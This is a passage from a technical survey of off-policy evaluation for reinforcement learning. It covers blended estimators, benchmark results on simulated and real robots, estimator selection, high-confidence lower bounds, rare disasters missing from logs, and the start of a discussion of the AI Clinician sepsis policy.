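On long tasks, the corrections may be so noisy that an evaluator would do better to accept some of the model's bias. Thomas and Brunskill address this trade-off in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. They first self-normalise the weights at each step to get a weighted doubly robust estimator. Their main method, MAGIC, then blends it with a learned model.

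Voloshin and colleagues explain that one can apply the weighted correction to the first part of each trajectory and use the model for the rest. Each possible switching point gives a different estimate. MAGIC searches for the combination of these estimates with the lowest mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the blend combines two estimates: a corrected estimate that is unbiased with variance v, and a model's estimate with bias b and negligible variance. The best weight for the model is v/(v + b²). If the model's bias is 0.05 and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.027, as in the plant, the model should get 23% of the weight. If the standard error is 0.34, the minimum for the ten-decision example with 100,000 episodes, the model should get 98%.

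In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the model's bias, b, and has to estimate it from the same log. When the corrected estimate is very noisy, the blend relies most heavily on the model, but the log offers little evidence about the model's bias. The evaluator also has to choose which switching points to consider.

### Combining value models with state ratios

Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, keep the correction but replace the weights that multiply over time with the state-action ratios from the previous section, one for each step. Without discounting, the estimate from one episode is

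Σₜ [ wₜ × (rₜ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)) + wₜ₋₁ × V̂(sₜ) ]

where wₜ is the ratio for the state and action at step t, and w₀ = 1. The evaluator learns both the ratios and Q̂ on some parts of the log and applies the formula to the others, in rotation. The name "double reinforcement learning" refers to these two learning tasks.

Because the two errors multiply, neither part has to be very accurate. Kallus and Uehara show that the method reaches the lowest possible error in large samples if both errors shrink like one over the fourth root of the number of episodes. With 10,000 episodes, two errors of about 0.1 multiply to about 0.01, roughly the usual size of sampling error. If only one part converges to the truth, the estimate still converges, though perhaps more slowly.

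They also calculate what the Markov assumption is worth. With it, the lowest achievable error generally grows polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially.

In return, the evaluator loses the guarantee that one half of the doubly robust estimator is correct. Trajectory weights are correct by design if the controller randomises its actions and logs the probabilities, whatever the value model predicts. Double reinforcement learning replaces them with state ratios, which the evaluator has to learn even if the propensities are known exactly. If the log omits a lasting condition, such as wear on a relief valve, both the ratios and the value model can be wrong.

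## How accurate are the estimates where the truth could be checked?

Researchers test an estimator in cases where they can also measure the true value. They record a log under one policy and use it to estimate the value of a candidate policy. Then they run the candidate many times, in a simulator or on a real machine, and average its returns. They usually do this for a set of candidates, since an estimator can be right about one policy by luck.

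### Three measures of accuracy

Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, compare the estimates with the true values in three ways:

- Absolute error is the distance between the estimated and the true value, |V̂ − V|.
- Rank correlation compares the order of the candidates by estimate with their true order. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
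- Regret@k is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the best one among the k candidates with the highest estimates. With k = 1, it is the cost of simply choosing the top-ranked candidate. A larger k suits a team that can afford k live trials.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose three new agents for the plant intervene with probability 0, 0.05 and 0.10 at each decision. All three are worse than the current controller, which succeeds in 75.8% of episodes.

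| Chance of intervening | True value | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0.720 |
| 0.05 | 0.715 | 0.865 | 0.715 |
| 0.10 | 0.730 | 0.880 | 0.710 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.150 | 0.013 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | −1 |
| Regret@1 | | 0 | 0.030 |

Estimator A ranks the agents perfectly, but it puts the best one's success rate at 0.88 when the true rate is 0.73, below the present controller's 0.758. Estimator B ranks the agents in reverse order, but all its estimates are below 0.758, so the plant's owners would rightly keep the present controller. Rank correlation and regret don't measure error that all the candidates share. This does no harm if a team only wants to know which agents to try first, but it matters a lot if the team wants to know whether the best one is good enough to run.

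### Two benchmark studies

Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments, with horizons from 2 to 1,000 decisions. The environments included small graphs and grids, Mountain Car, and Enduro, an Atari racing game in which the policy works from screen pixels. They found each candidate policy's true value by running it 10,000 times, and counted how often each method's error came within 10% of the best method's error.

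| Method | How often it was near the best |
|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 23.7% |
| State ratios | 19.0% |
| MAGIC with a multi-step version of fitted Q evaluation | 17.3% |
| Multi-step version of fitted Q evaluation | 15.0% |
| Per-decision importance sampling, self-normalised | 4.7% |

Even the most successful of the methods that Voloshin and colleagues recommend was near the top less than a third of the time. The most accurate method depended on the conditions. When the recorded state left out relevant information, methods that combined a value model with importance weights did much better than value models alone. In random environments, or with little data, value models alone often did better. Learned simulators worked well with few states and plenty of data but were among the worst methods when the state was an image.

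A method can also be close to the best and still be inaccurate. In Enduro, no method that predicts returns directly was convincingly better than simply averaging the logged returns, which estimates the value of the policy that collected the data rather than the one being evaluated. Voloshin and colleagues conclude that the hardest environments "break all estimators".

They also questioned the common view that long horizons are the main cause of error. Starting from a short task with two similar policies, they lengthened the task in one experiment and made the policies less similar in another, so that the largest possible trajectory weight was the same in both. The estimates became about 10 times less accurate with the longer task and about 100 times less accurate with the less similar policies.

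All these tests had full overlap and a small set of possible actions. Fu and colleagues built a benchmark with continuous actions, no recorded propensities, and 10 to 96 candidates per task. The tasks are all simulated and range from swinging up a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run.

Half of the benchmark gives the estimators favourable conditions. The logs come from agents that were still learning and so tried many different things, and the candidates learned from those same logs. The other half includes narrower logs, some from human operators, and most of its candidates were trained separately, so they are more likely to do things the log does not cover. Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 for the favourable half and 0.25 for the other. No method came close to perfect on any of the three measures.

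In the favourable half, learned simulators and fitted Q evaluation clearly beat importance sampling and learned density ratios. The best simulator had a median absolute error of 9.7 over nine tasks, compared with 44.3 for importance sampling. In the harder half, fitted Q evaluation had the smallest errors on average, but importance sampling and a doubly robust estimator ranked the candidates better. On the hardest tasks, mazes for a simulated walking robot, no method estimated values well, and only importance sampling consistently ranked the candidates better than chance.

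Small choices in how a method was built could matter as much as the choice of method. On the humanoid task, one version of fitted Q evaluation had a regret@5 of 0.99, where 1 is the gap between the best and worst candidates. The five candidates it ranked highest were all nearly as bad as the worst one. Another version had a regret@5 of 0.24.

On tasks where the best simulator did badly, it gave all the candidate policies similar values. Where fitted Q evaluation did badly, it severely overestimated poor policies, which is the more dangerous mistake for someone deciding what to deploy.

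### Robot arms and race cars

Simulated tasks leave out much of what makes real machines unpredictable. An early test on real hardware came from Google, where engineers wanted to choose among robot-grasping models without trying each one on a robot. *Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, 2019) describes their method, which assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same effect and that each attempt ends in success or failure. (The plant does not meet the first condition, because the same actions there sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.) An action is "effective" if success is still possible after it, and "catastrophic" if failure is certain.

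The score measures how well a model's Q function separates effective actions from those that ruin an attempt. All the actions in a successful attempt must have been effective, but a failed attempt does not show which action ruined it. The method therefore uses techniques for learning from data in which only some positive cases are labeled.

The engineers scored 15 models on logged data, then measured how often each one succeeded on real robots. Success rates ranged from 17% to 91%. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, the best version of the score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with real success, compared with 0.48 for a standard measure of error in the Q function. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) reports that the logs came from two policies much weaker than the best model, with success rates of 28% and 51%. With data from the weaker policy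 alone, the correlation was only slightly lower.

This is strong evidence about ranking, but the score does not estimate the success rate. Three models that succeeded in 86% to 88% of real grasps had scores between 0.15 and 0.17. An engineer could use such scores to choose which models to test, but would still need the tests to find out how often a model's grasps succeed.

In *Deep Off-Policy Evaluation for Autonomous Racing Cars*, a master's thesis at TU Wien, Kresse (2024) tested estimates of value as well as rankings. In the experiment, 55 agents drove a miniature race car around one track. The agents were differently tuned versions of two hand-written controllers, with some random noise added to their actions. The estimators used a log of 480 runs by 40 of the agents. The other 15 were the candidates, and Kresse measured their true values from 825 further runs, mostly 50 per agent. Each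 run lasted at most 250 decisions and ended early if the car was about to crash.

The table gives results for a reward based on progress around the track. The candidates' average returns were roughly between 5 and 45.

| Method | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error | Regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kresse's version of self-normalised importance sampling | 0.81 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Kresse's learned simulator, average of five | 0.81 | 3.4 | 0 |
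| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.75 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Learned simulator from earlier work | 0.56 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| Hand-built simulator | −0.22 | 9.9 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.35 | 32.5 | 17.0 |

Errors of 3 or 4 points on this scale are small enough to be useful. Ordinary importance sampling failed because its weights shrank almost to zero within a few decisions, and its estimates shrank with them. A doubly robust estimator built on the same weights therefore gave almost the same results as fitted Q evaluation alone. Kresse's version of importance sampling works better because it accounts for runs that end early.

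The hand-built simulator's failure is perhaps more surprising, because engineers routinely rely on simulators. Kresse used an existing one with its default settings. Some fast agents crashed in the simulator but stayed on the real track. Some others drove smoothly in the simulator but swerved from side to side on the real track, which made them crash more often.

Results were worse for how long the car drove without crashing, the closest of Kresse's four rewards to a measure of safety. The highest rank correlation was 0.71, and the hand-built simulator's was −0.36. For a reward that favoured gentle control, one version of fitted Q evaluation had a rank correlation of 0.88 but a regret of 10.6, because it got the top of the ranking wrong. On the same reward, the hand-built simulator had a respectable rank correlation of 0.54, but its average error was 27.8, larger than any learned simulator's.

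Kresse developed the two best methods after seeing how published ones failed on this car and track, so they still need testing elsewhere. Fitted Q evaluation needed less adaptation and did nearly as well, but it took two to four hours of training for each candidate and reward. The logged agents also used the same two controllers as the candidates, which made the candidates easier to evaluate than a new kind of controller would have been.

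### Newer tests on robots

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns robots that act on camera images. A common shortcut is to show a policy the recorded situations and measure how far its actions differ from a demonstrator's. *Physical AI* cites SIMPLER, a test of this shortcut on six versions of a Google robot's policy and three kinds of task. The average correlation with real success was 0.31 for the shortcut and 0.92 for a simulator whose images resembled the real scene. The gap is large, though six versions are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

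*RACE* (2026) illustrates why small differences in actions can mislead. One policy leaves the demonstrated route and breaks a cup, while another is always slightly off the route but still reaches its destination. An evaluator also needs to know whether a policy can recover from its deviations. *RACE* proposes a score based on a policy's predictions for a fixed set of successful recordings, meant for shortlisting policies before real tests. *RoboFQE* (2026) instead adapts value-based evaluation to camera-based policies, to avoid the effort of building a simulator and the errors that accumulate in a learned one.

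Letting a candidate act in a simulated future does not always improve the ranking. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) compares four ways of using recorded runs to evaluate programs that estimate a robot's position. Plain replay of the recordings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the results of runs in which the programs guided the robot's controller. The correlation was 0.74, the lowest of the four, when each estimated position also determined the simulated robot's next movement. An error in the position then led to a wrong movement, which affected everything that followed.

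The real trials that check these methods are often small. According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), researchers typically compare robot policies on only 20 to 30 real attempts. If two policies both succeed 80% of the time and each gets 25 attempts, the difference between their measured success rates has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so an estimator could rank two policies correctly and still appear wrong. In Google's test, seven robot arms made 102 attempts each, which reduces the standard error for a single model to less than 2 points.

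Estimates have probably become better at ranking candidates since the 2021 benchmark. In simulation, the diffusion method of Goli and colleagues achieved rank correlations that were all well above the 0.25 Fu and colleagues reported for their harder tasks, although the logs and candidates were different. The evidence on absolute values has improved less. The correlations for grasping and for SIMPLER's simulator were high, but they would be the same if every estimate were 20 points too high. Kresse's results from a single track are therefore the best evidence here that an estimated value can be close to the truth on a real machine.

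### Choosing an estimator without the truth

There are dozens of estimators to choose from, and the benchmarks show that none is reliable in every setting. Voloshin and colleagues offer a decision tree for choosing one, based on questions such as how different the policies are, whether the propensities are known, and whether the model can represent the environment. They admit that these questions are often hard to answer in practice.

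If the log comes from several policies, the evaluator can treat one of them as a test case. Suppose again that half of the plant's log comes from an older controller that intervened with probability 0.5. The evaluator can estimate that controller's value from the other half of the log, then compare the estimate with the controller's actual success rate. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025) point out in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* that this approach finds the best estimator for the test policy, which may not be the best one for the candidate. An intervention has a weight of 2.5 for the older controller and 4 for the new agent, so an estimator could be much more accurate for the older controller than for the new agent.

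Cief and colleagues adapt cross-validation, the usual way of choosing models in supervised learning, so that it works with a single logging policy:

1. Choose a "validator", an unbiased estimator such as importance sampling.
2. Split the log at random into two parts.
3. Apply each competing estimator to one part and the validator to the other, and record the squared difference between the results.
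4. Repeat with new splits, and average the squared differences for each estimator.
5. Choose the estimator with the lowest average after adding one standard error, then apply it to the whole log.

The validator may be very noisy, but on average its noise adds the same amount to every estimator's score. If the two parts of the log are independent, the expected score is

(estimator's bias)² + (estimator's variance) + (validator's variance)

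For the two-decision plant, with 1,000 episodes split into equal halves and ordinary importance sampling as the validator, the expected scores are as follows.

| Estimator | Squared bias | Variance | Validator's variance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised | 0.000 | 0.0011 | 0.0184 | 0.0195 |
| Self-normalised, clipped at 4 | 0.0015 | 0.0006 | 0.0184 | 0.0205 |
| Ordinary, clipped at 4 | 0.208 | 0.0014 | 0.0184 | 0.228 |

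Cross-validation would easily reject the last estimator because of its large bias. But it would choose correctly between the other two only slightly more than half the time, because the validator's error is usually larger than the difference between those estimators. More splits would not help much, since they all reuse the same 1,000 episodes. Cief and colleagues reduce the noise by giving more of the log to either the estimator or the validator, whichever has the higher variance.

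One study tested cross-validation as a way to choose between estimators, using nine public datasets with between 214 and 20,000 examples each. The policy chose a label for each example and got a reward of 1 if it was right. Because the correct labels were known, the study could calculate the true value of every policy. When the choice was between importance sampling, a reward model and a doubly robust estimator, cross-validation avoided the worst option and did better on average than two earlier selection methods. It also worked with a doubly robust validator on data where the doubly robust estimator did poorly.

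In a larger test, Cief and colleagues used cross-validation to tune seven other estimators across 90 combinations of dataset, logging policy and candidate. Settings recommended by theory, where they existed, were generally the best, but cross-validation often matched them. When they used cross-validation to choose both the estimator and its settings, the mean squared error was about a tenth of that from the only earlier method that could choose both.

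All of these tests involved a single decision, and Cief and colleagues leave longer tasks for future work. The difficulty with longer tasks is finding a good validator. In the earlier ten-decision example, importance sampling gave estimates that were much too low for most logs, so using it as the validator would usually favour estimators that are also too low. Similarly, Cief and colleagues found that biased validators tend to favour estimators with the same bias.

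A hidden confounder can bias both the validator and the estimators, as it would in the example of the operators who listened to the valve. Cross-validation would then show close agreement even though all the estimates were wrong.

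## Can the estimate come with a guarantee, and does it cover rare disasters?

The importance-sampling estimate for the new plant agent is 0.908, well above the present controller's 0.758. But its standard error is 0.096, so another log of the same size could easily have given 0.80 or 1.00. Before switching, the plant's owners would want a figure that the true value is very likely to exceed. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) show how to compute one in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*.

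The method takes a log, a candidate and an acceptable error probability δ (delta), and returns a lower bound on the candidate's value. The probability that this bound is above the true value is at most δ. The owners deploy the candidate only if the bound is higher than the current policy's value. With δ = 0.05, a candidate that is no better than the current policy passes at most 5% of the time, measured over all the logs the controller could have produced. The chance that a candidate which passed is bad is a different number, because it also depends on how many bad candidates the team submits.

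### Computing the bound

Let X = wR be the weighted return of an episode, X̄ the average of X over n episodes, s its standard deviation and b its largest possible value. In the plant, b is 16, for a success after two interventions. There are four common ways to get a lower bound:

- Hoeffding's inequality: X̄ − b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))
- Empirical Bernstein inequality: X̄ − s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))
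- Normal approximation: X̄ − 1.645 s/√n, for δ = 0.05
- Bootstrap: draw n episodes from the log at random, with repeats allowed, recompute the estimate, do this a few thousand times and take roughly the 5th percentile of the results. A common version, called BCa, adjusts the percentile for skewed data.

The table applies them to the log of 1,000 plant episodes. The doubly robust rows use a constant prediction of 0.80, fixed in advance. The last column gives the log size at which about half of all logs would lead to approval of the new agent.

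| Estimate | Bound | Lower bound at 95% | Above 0.758? | Episodes for an even chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Hoeffding | 0.29 | No | 17,000 |
| Importance sampling | Empirical Bernstein | 0.51 | No | 4,700 |
| Importance sampling | Normal | 0.75 | No | 1,100 |
| Importance sampling | Bootstrap (BCa) | 0.77 | Barely | 900 |
| Doubly robust | Empirical Bernstein | 0.70 | No | 1,500 |
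| Doubly robust | Normal | 0.86 | Yes | 90 |

The new agent is better, so every "No" in the table is a missed improvement. The bounds differ because they make different assumptions. Hoeffding's inequality requires only independent episodes and a correct maximum b, so it must hold for the worst distribution with that range. The empirical Bernstein bound makes the same assumptions but also uses the observed spread. It divides b by n instead of √n, so the effect of the range shrinks faster as the log grows.

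The normal approximation assumes that the average would follow a bell curve from one log to the next, which is reasonable for large logs but not when a few episodes have most of the weight. The 90 episodes in the last row would include fewer than four double interventions on average, so that figure is unreliable. The bootstrap treats the log as a small copy of everything that could have happened, so an event missing from the log is missing from every resample. None of these bounds accounts for hidden confounding, which biases the estimate itself.

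A doubly robust estimate doesn't make the strict bounds much more useful. Its values in the plant run from −12, for a failure after two interventions, to 4, for a success. That range is also 16 wide, so Hoeffding's inequality again gives 0.29. Jiang and Li acknowledge that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and use normal approximations instead.

The bound should exceed the true value in 5% of logs, but the normal approximation errs in opposite directions for the two estimators. With importance sampling, the rare extreme values are large and positive, so a log with too few of them gives a bound that is too low. The bound exceeds the true value in only about 4% of logs. With the doubly robust estimate, the rare extreme values are the −12s. A log of 1,000 episodes has two of these on average, but about 14% of such logs have none, which makes the estimate too high and its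 standard error too small. As a result, the bound exceeds the true value in about 7% of all logs.

### Longer tasks

On longer tasks, the strict bounds become too loose to be useful. Thomas and colleagues tested them on a simplified Mountain Car task with 20 decisions and 100,000 trajectories. Returns lay between 0 and 1, and the average weighted return was 0.191. The largest weighted return in the log was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Because the bounds depend on the largest possible value, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million, and the empirical Bernstein inequality gave about −130,000.

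They solved this by replacing every weighted return above a threshold c with c. Clipping made the plant estimates too low, but for a lower bound a downward error is on the safe side. A lower threshold shrinks the range but also lowers the average, so the evaluator has to balance the two. In this test the best threshold was around 100, and the bound rose to 0.154. The proof requires a threshold that does not depend on the data used for the bound, so the method chooses c on one-twentieth of the log and computes the bound on the rest. (Clipping would not help in the two-decision plant, where the largest weighted return is only 16.)

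Thomas and colleagues also tested the method on online advertising, using a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per user over 20 decisions, and the new one earned 0.086. With 2 million trajectories, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just above the existing policy's result. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. A website with several hundred thousand visitors a day can collect that many trajectories in weeks, but a plant with a few alarms a day could never collect enough.

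Approximate bounds need far less data. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, compared three lower bounds on a skewed distribution that resembles weighted returns. In 100,000 trials, the clipped bound never exceeded the true mean. The bound from Student's t-test, a close relative of the normal approximation, exceeded it less than 5% of the time with small samples, and the error rate approached 5% as the samples grew. The BCa bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at all sample sizes. On three test problems, the bootstrap could support improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. The share of policies wrongly approved was below 0.6% on Mountain Car and zero on the other two. Thomas and colleagues call methods based on the clipped bound "safe" and the others "semi-safe", because the others rest on an assumption that is reasonable but usually false.

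Even the empirical Bernstein bound needs a finite range, so it can't be used if the weights can have infinite variance. For single decisions, *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) replaces the finite range with the weaker assumption that, for some ε between 0 and 1, the average of (wR)^(1+ε) is below a fixed limit.

### Many candidates and repeated tests

The 5% error rate applies to one test of one candidate. Suppose a team tests 20 agents, each no better than the present controller. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one agent passed could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Candidates judged on the same log have related errors, so the chance is usually lower, but it is still far above 5%. Choosing the agent with the highest estimate also raises the error rate, because that estimate is often the one most inflated by chance.

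One remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With 20 agents, each test then has an error probability of 0.0025, and the chance of any false approval is at most 5%. The doubly robust bound for the new agent falls only from 0.86 to 0.83, which is still enough to approve it.

Dividing δ doesn't work when a learning algorithm searches through thousands of policies or more, so Thomas and colleagues split the log instead. The algorithm uses one-fifth of the trajectories to choose a single candidate, and the evaluator tests that candidate once on the other four-fifths. In the plant, using 800 episodes instead of 1,000 barely changes the doubly robust bound. But if the candidate fails and the team adjusts it and retests it on the same episodes, the test data are no longer fresh, because the new candidate depends partly on them.

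Checking the bound repeatedly as a log grows causes a similar problem, since every check is another chance to pass by luck. *The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) treats the test as a series of bets, which remains valid however often the evaluator checks. The evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets on each new episode. The bets must be fair or unfavourable in every environment where the candidate is no better than the current policy. In those environments, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to at most 1 in 20, so an evaluator who reaches 20 can approve the candidate at the 5% level.

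For the plant, a good bet multiplies the money by these factors:

| Interventions | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| One | 1 | 1 |
| None | 0.98 | 1.05 |

The new agent is better than the controller only if episodes with two interventions succeed more often than episodes with none. If the two success rates are equal, the average factor is 1, so the bet is fair. With the plant's true rates of 0.95 and 0.70, the money grows by about 0.77% per episode and reaches 20 units after about 390 episodes. Wang proves that no valid test can need fewer episodes on average. A simpler bet, based only on the weighted difference (w − 1)R, would need about 2,000 episodes because it ignores failures.

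The evaluator has to learn the best bet from the log. In Wang's simulations, a method that does this typically stopped after 1.1 to 1.6 times the theoretical minimum number of episodes. Older methods of the kind Thomas and colleagues proposed needed 9 to 52 times as many episodes as this method, or failed. These were small problems with known propensities, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a large system.

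### Can the tests recognise a better policy?

A test can avoid false approvals by never approving anything, so it also matters whether it recognises real improvements. In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) studied whether bootstrap bounds could recognise when a policy learned from a log had become better than the policy that produced the log. They used Mountain Car, with a log from a partly trained agent that took random actions 30% of the time. In each of ten rounds, a learning algorithm received 20 new trajectories and the evaluator received 280 others for the test. They ran each learned policy 1,000 times to estimate its true value, and repeated the whole experiment 40 times.

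Two of the three learning algorithms produced policies better than the logging policy. The third copied the logged actions, so it could only match that policy. The better policies were never approved using self-normalised importance sampling with a bootstrap bound, but they were approved using bounds from a learned simulator and from a weighted doubly robust estimator, in one case by the fourth round.

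Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, found the same pattern on a second task, in which the policy swings a pendulum upright. For one learning algorithm on Mountain Car, the bound from importance sampling was off by 49 points on average, compared with 8 for the simulator and 6 for the doubly robust estimator. Estimates without a bound sometimes overestimated the learned policy, while the bounds exceeded the true value in no more than the permitted 5% of cases.

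These results come from tasks that are easy to model. On Mountain Car, the simulator had to learn only the next state, because the reward and the end of the episode followed from it. On a harder task, the simulator may be biased, and resampling the log does not remove that bias, so the bound can be narrow and wrong. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), which introduced the simulator-based bound, calls it approximate. Abdelwahed and colleagues acknowledge that the bootstrap has no guarantee for a finite log. Researchers are still looking for ways to use simulated data safely. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to build confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data.

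Abdelwahed and colleagues also applied the test to hospital records of sepsis treatment. The doubly robust bound eventually rose above the value of the doctors' decisions, but the bounds from importance sampling and the simulator did not. Nobody knows which was right, because no patient was treated under the learned policy. The team had too few records to use new patients for each of its 20 tests, so it reused the same ones, which it notes weakens the stated confidence.

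### From the average to the worst cases

Even a perfect bound on the average does not limit how bad single episodes can be. To study these, an evaluator can estimate the whole distribution of returns. The estimated probability that the candidate's return is at most x is

F̂(x) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ × 1{Rᵢ ≤ x}

where the last factor is 1 if the episode's return is at most x, and 0 otherwise. Wang cites Chandak and colleagues (2021) for "universal" off-policy evaluation, which takes this wider view. Once the evaluator has the distribution, quantiles and other measures of risk follow from it. One common measure is the average of the worst 5% of episodes, known in finance as conditional value at risk.

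Suppose the plant loses an hour of production with each intervention and another 20 hours with each shutdown. Reweighting the log gives the following losses.

| Hours lost per episode | Present controller | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.24 | 3.44 |
| 90th percentile | 20 | 2 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 21.04 | 21.64 |

The new agent loses less production on average, and nine in ten of its episodes lose no more than two hours. But its worst episodes are slightly worse than the controller's, because more of its shutdowns follow two interventions. This last comparison is fragile because most of the agent's worst 5% comes from two logged shutdowns, each with a weight of 16. If the log contained neither, the two policies' worst 5% would look the same.

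Conformal methods instead give a range for the return of a single new episode. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that errors in the estimated weights reduce the guaranteed probability by at most a fixed amount. If a range should contain 90% of returns and the weights are off by 0.05 in the relevant measure, it contains at least 85%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) applies similar ideas to windows of a few steps, so the weights do not have to cover whole trajectories. Neither method is designed to cover rare disasters. A range that contains 95% of returns can leave out one episode in 20, and a disaster that happens once in 1,000 episodes could easily be among those left out.

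### A disaster too rare for the log

Suppose two interventions in the same episode put a thermal shock on a pipe, and the pipe bursts in one of every 1,000 such episodes. The log of 1,000 episodes has only 40 with two interventions. The chance that the pipe bursts in none of those 40 is 0.999⁴⁰, or 96%. The new agent would intervene twice in 64% of its episodes, so the owners should expect about six bursts over 10,000 episodes.

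Reweighting doesn't help. The estimator is unbiased, but no single log gives an estimate close to the true burst rate of 0.064% of episodes. In 96% of logs, the estimate is exactly zero. In nearly all the others, a single burst with a weight of 16 gives an estimate of 1.6%, which is 25 times the true rate.

An evaluator can still use the log to rule out high burst rates. If the rate per double intervention were p, the chance of 40 episodes without a burst would be (1 − p)⁴⁰. This chance falls below 5% when p is above 7.2%, so the evaluator can rule out only rates above 7.2% at 95% confidence. At 7.2%, the new agent would have about 460 bursts in 10,000 episodes.

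| Episodes in the log | Double interventions, none with a burst | Highest burst rate not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 7.2% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 0.75% |
| 75,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 750,000 | 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a burst gets the same reward as an ordinary failure, bursts hardly affect the agent's value. If the reward is −1,000 instead, the agent's true value falls from 0.908 to about 0.27, while the controller's falls only from 0.758 to about 0.72. But 96% of logs contain no burst, and in those the doubly robust estimate is still about 0.91, with a normal bound of about 0.86. The nominal 95% test would therefore approve the agent, the worse policy, nearly every time.

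Hoeffding's inequality does not have this problem, because it uses the range of possible returns instead of the observed spread. But when a return of −1,000 is possible, its lower bound for the agent is about −620, which is valid but too low to be useful. To compute the bound, the evaluator also has to know that a burst is possible.

### Harms from actions the log lacks

The log has at least 40 double interventions, but no relevant episodes for the faulty-pump alarms described earlier, in which only the candidate would intervene. It therefore can't rule out any disaster rate from 0 to 100% for those alarms.

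If nobody ever intervenes in a pump alarm, a plant where intervening would always work produces the same logs as an otherwise identical plant where it would always cause an explosion. Any estimator would therefore be badly wrong about at least one of them. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) uses this kind of argument to derive a minimum error for any estimator, which depends on the probability that the log contains none of a given set of actions.

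A lower bound can remain valid if we assume that the missing actions lead to the worst outcome. Thomas and colleagues show that ordinary importance sampling makes this assumption automatically if the returns are scaled so that the worst possible return is 0. Missing episodes then add nothing to the average, as if they had all ended in the worst outcome. In the pump example, the estimate is 0.72, which is the candidate's value if intervening in a pump alarm always fails.

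Other estimators lack this protection. Self-normalising gives a 95% bound of about 0.78, and a doubly robust estimator with the earlier regression gives about 0.77, both above the true value of 0.72. Ordinary importance sampling also loses the protection if the team scores a success as 0 and a shutdown as −1, because a missing episode then counts as 0, the same as a success.

Wang proves that the worst-case assumption is unavoidable. When the log lacks some of the candidate's actions, a valid test can approve the candidate only if the candidate would beat the current policy even with the worst possible reward for each of those actions. The controller in the pump example succeeds in 78% of alarms, so no amount of data from it could justify approving the candidate. If the worst outcome is an explosion with a reward of −1,000, almost any candidate that takes an unlogged action will fail the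 test.

A team can instead change the candidate so that it avoids these actions. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, a method that lets a new policy depart from the existing one only for state-action pairs that appear in the log at least a set number of times. With this method, the new plant agent would hold in pump alarms, as the controller does. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) take a related approach to single decisions. Their algorithm finds all the policies whose estimated values are close to the best, and defers to a safe default or a human expert where these policies disagree.

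Neither approach protects against the burst pipe. If 40 appearances were required, the agent could still intervene twice, even though the log is compatible with a burst in 7% of those episodes.

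## What happened when logged data were used to judge treatment policies in medicine?

Since 2018, researchers have debated whether hospital records can show that a new treatment policy is better than what doctors do. Most of the debate is about sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much of each to give and when. Intensive care units keep detailed records of the treatments doctors gave and which patients survived.

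### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a policy for treating sepsis in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, taken from the public database MIMIC-III, and did a final test on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals.

| Element | In the AI Clinician |
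|---|---|
| Decisions | One every four hours, for up to 72 hours |
| State | 48 measurements, which a clustering algorithm sorted into 750 groups |
| Actions | 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels |
| Reward | +100 if the patient survived, −100 if the patient died |
| Discount factor | 0.99 |
| Logging policy | The doctors, with propensities estimated from the records |

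They counted how often each action led from one state to another, ignored transitions seen fewer than five times, and computed the best action for each state. They did this 500 times, each time using a different random four-fifths of the Boston patients. They then estimated each policy's value on the remaining fifth, using self-normalised importance sampling with bootstrap bounds, and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound. Picking the best of 500 bounds inflates that bound, but the test on the other hospitals used fresh data.

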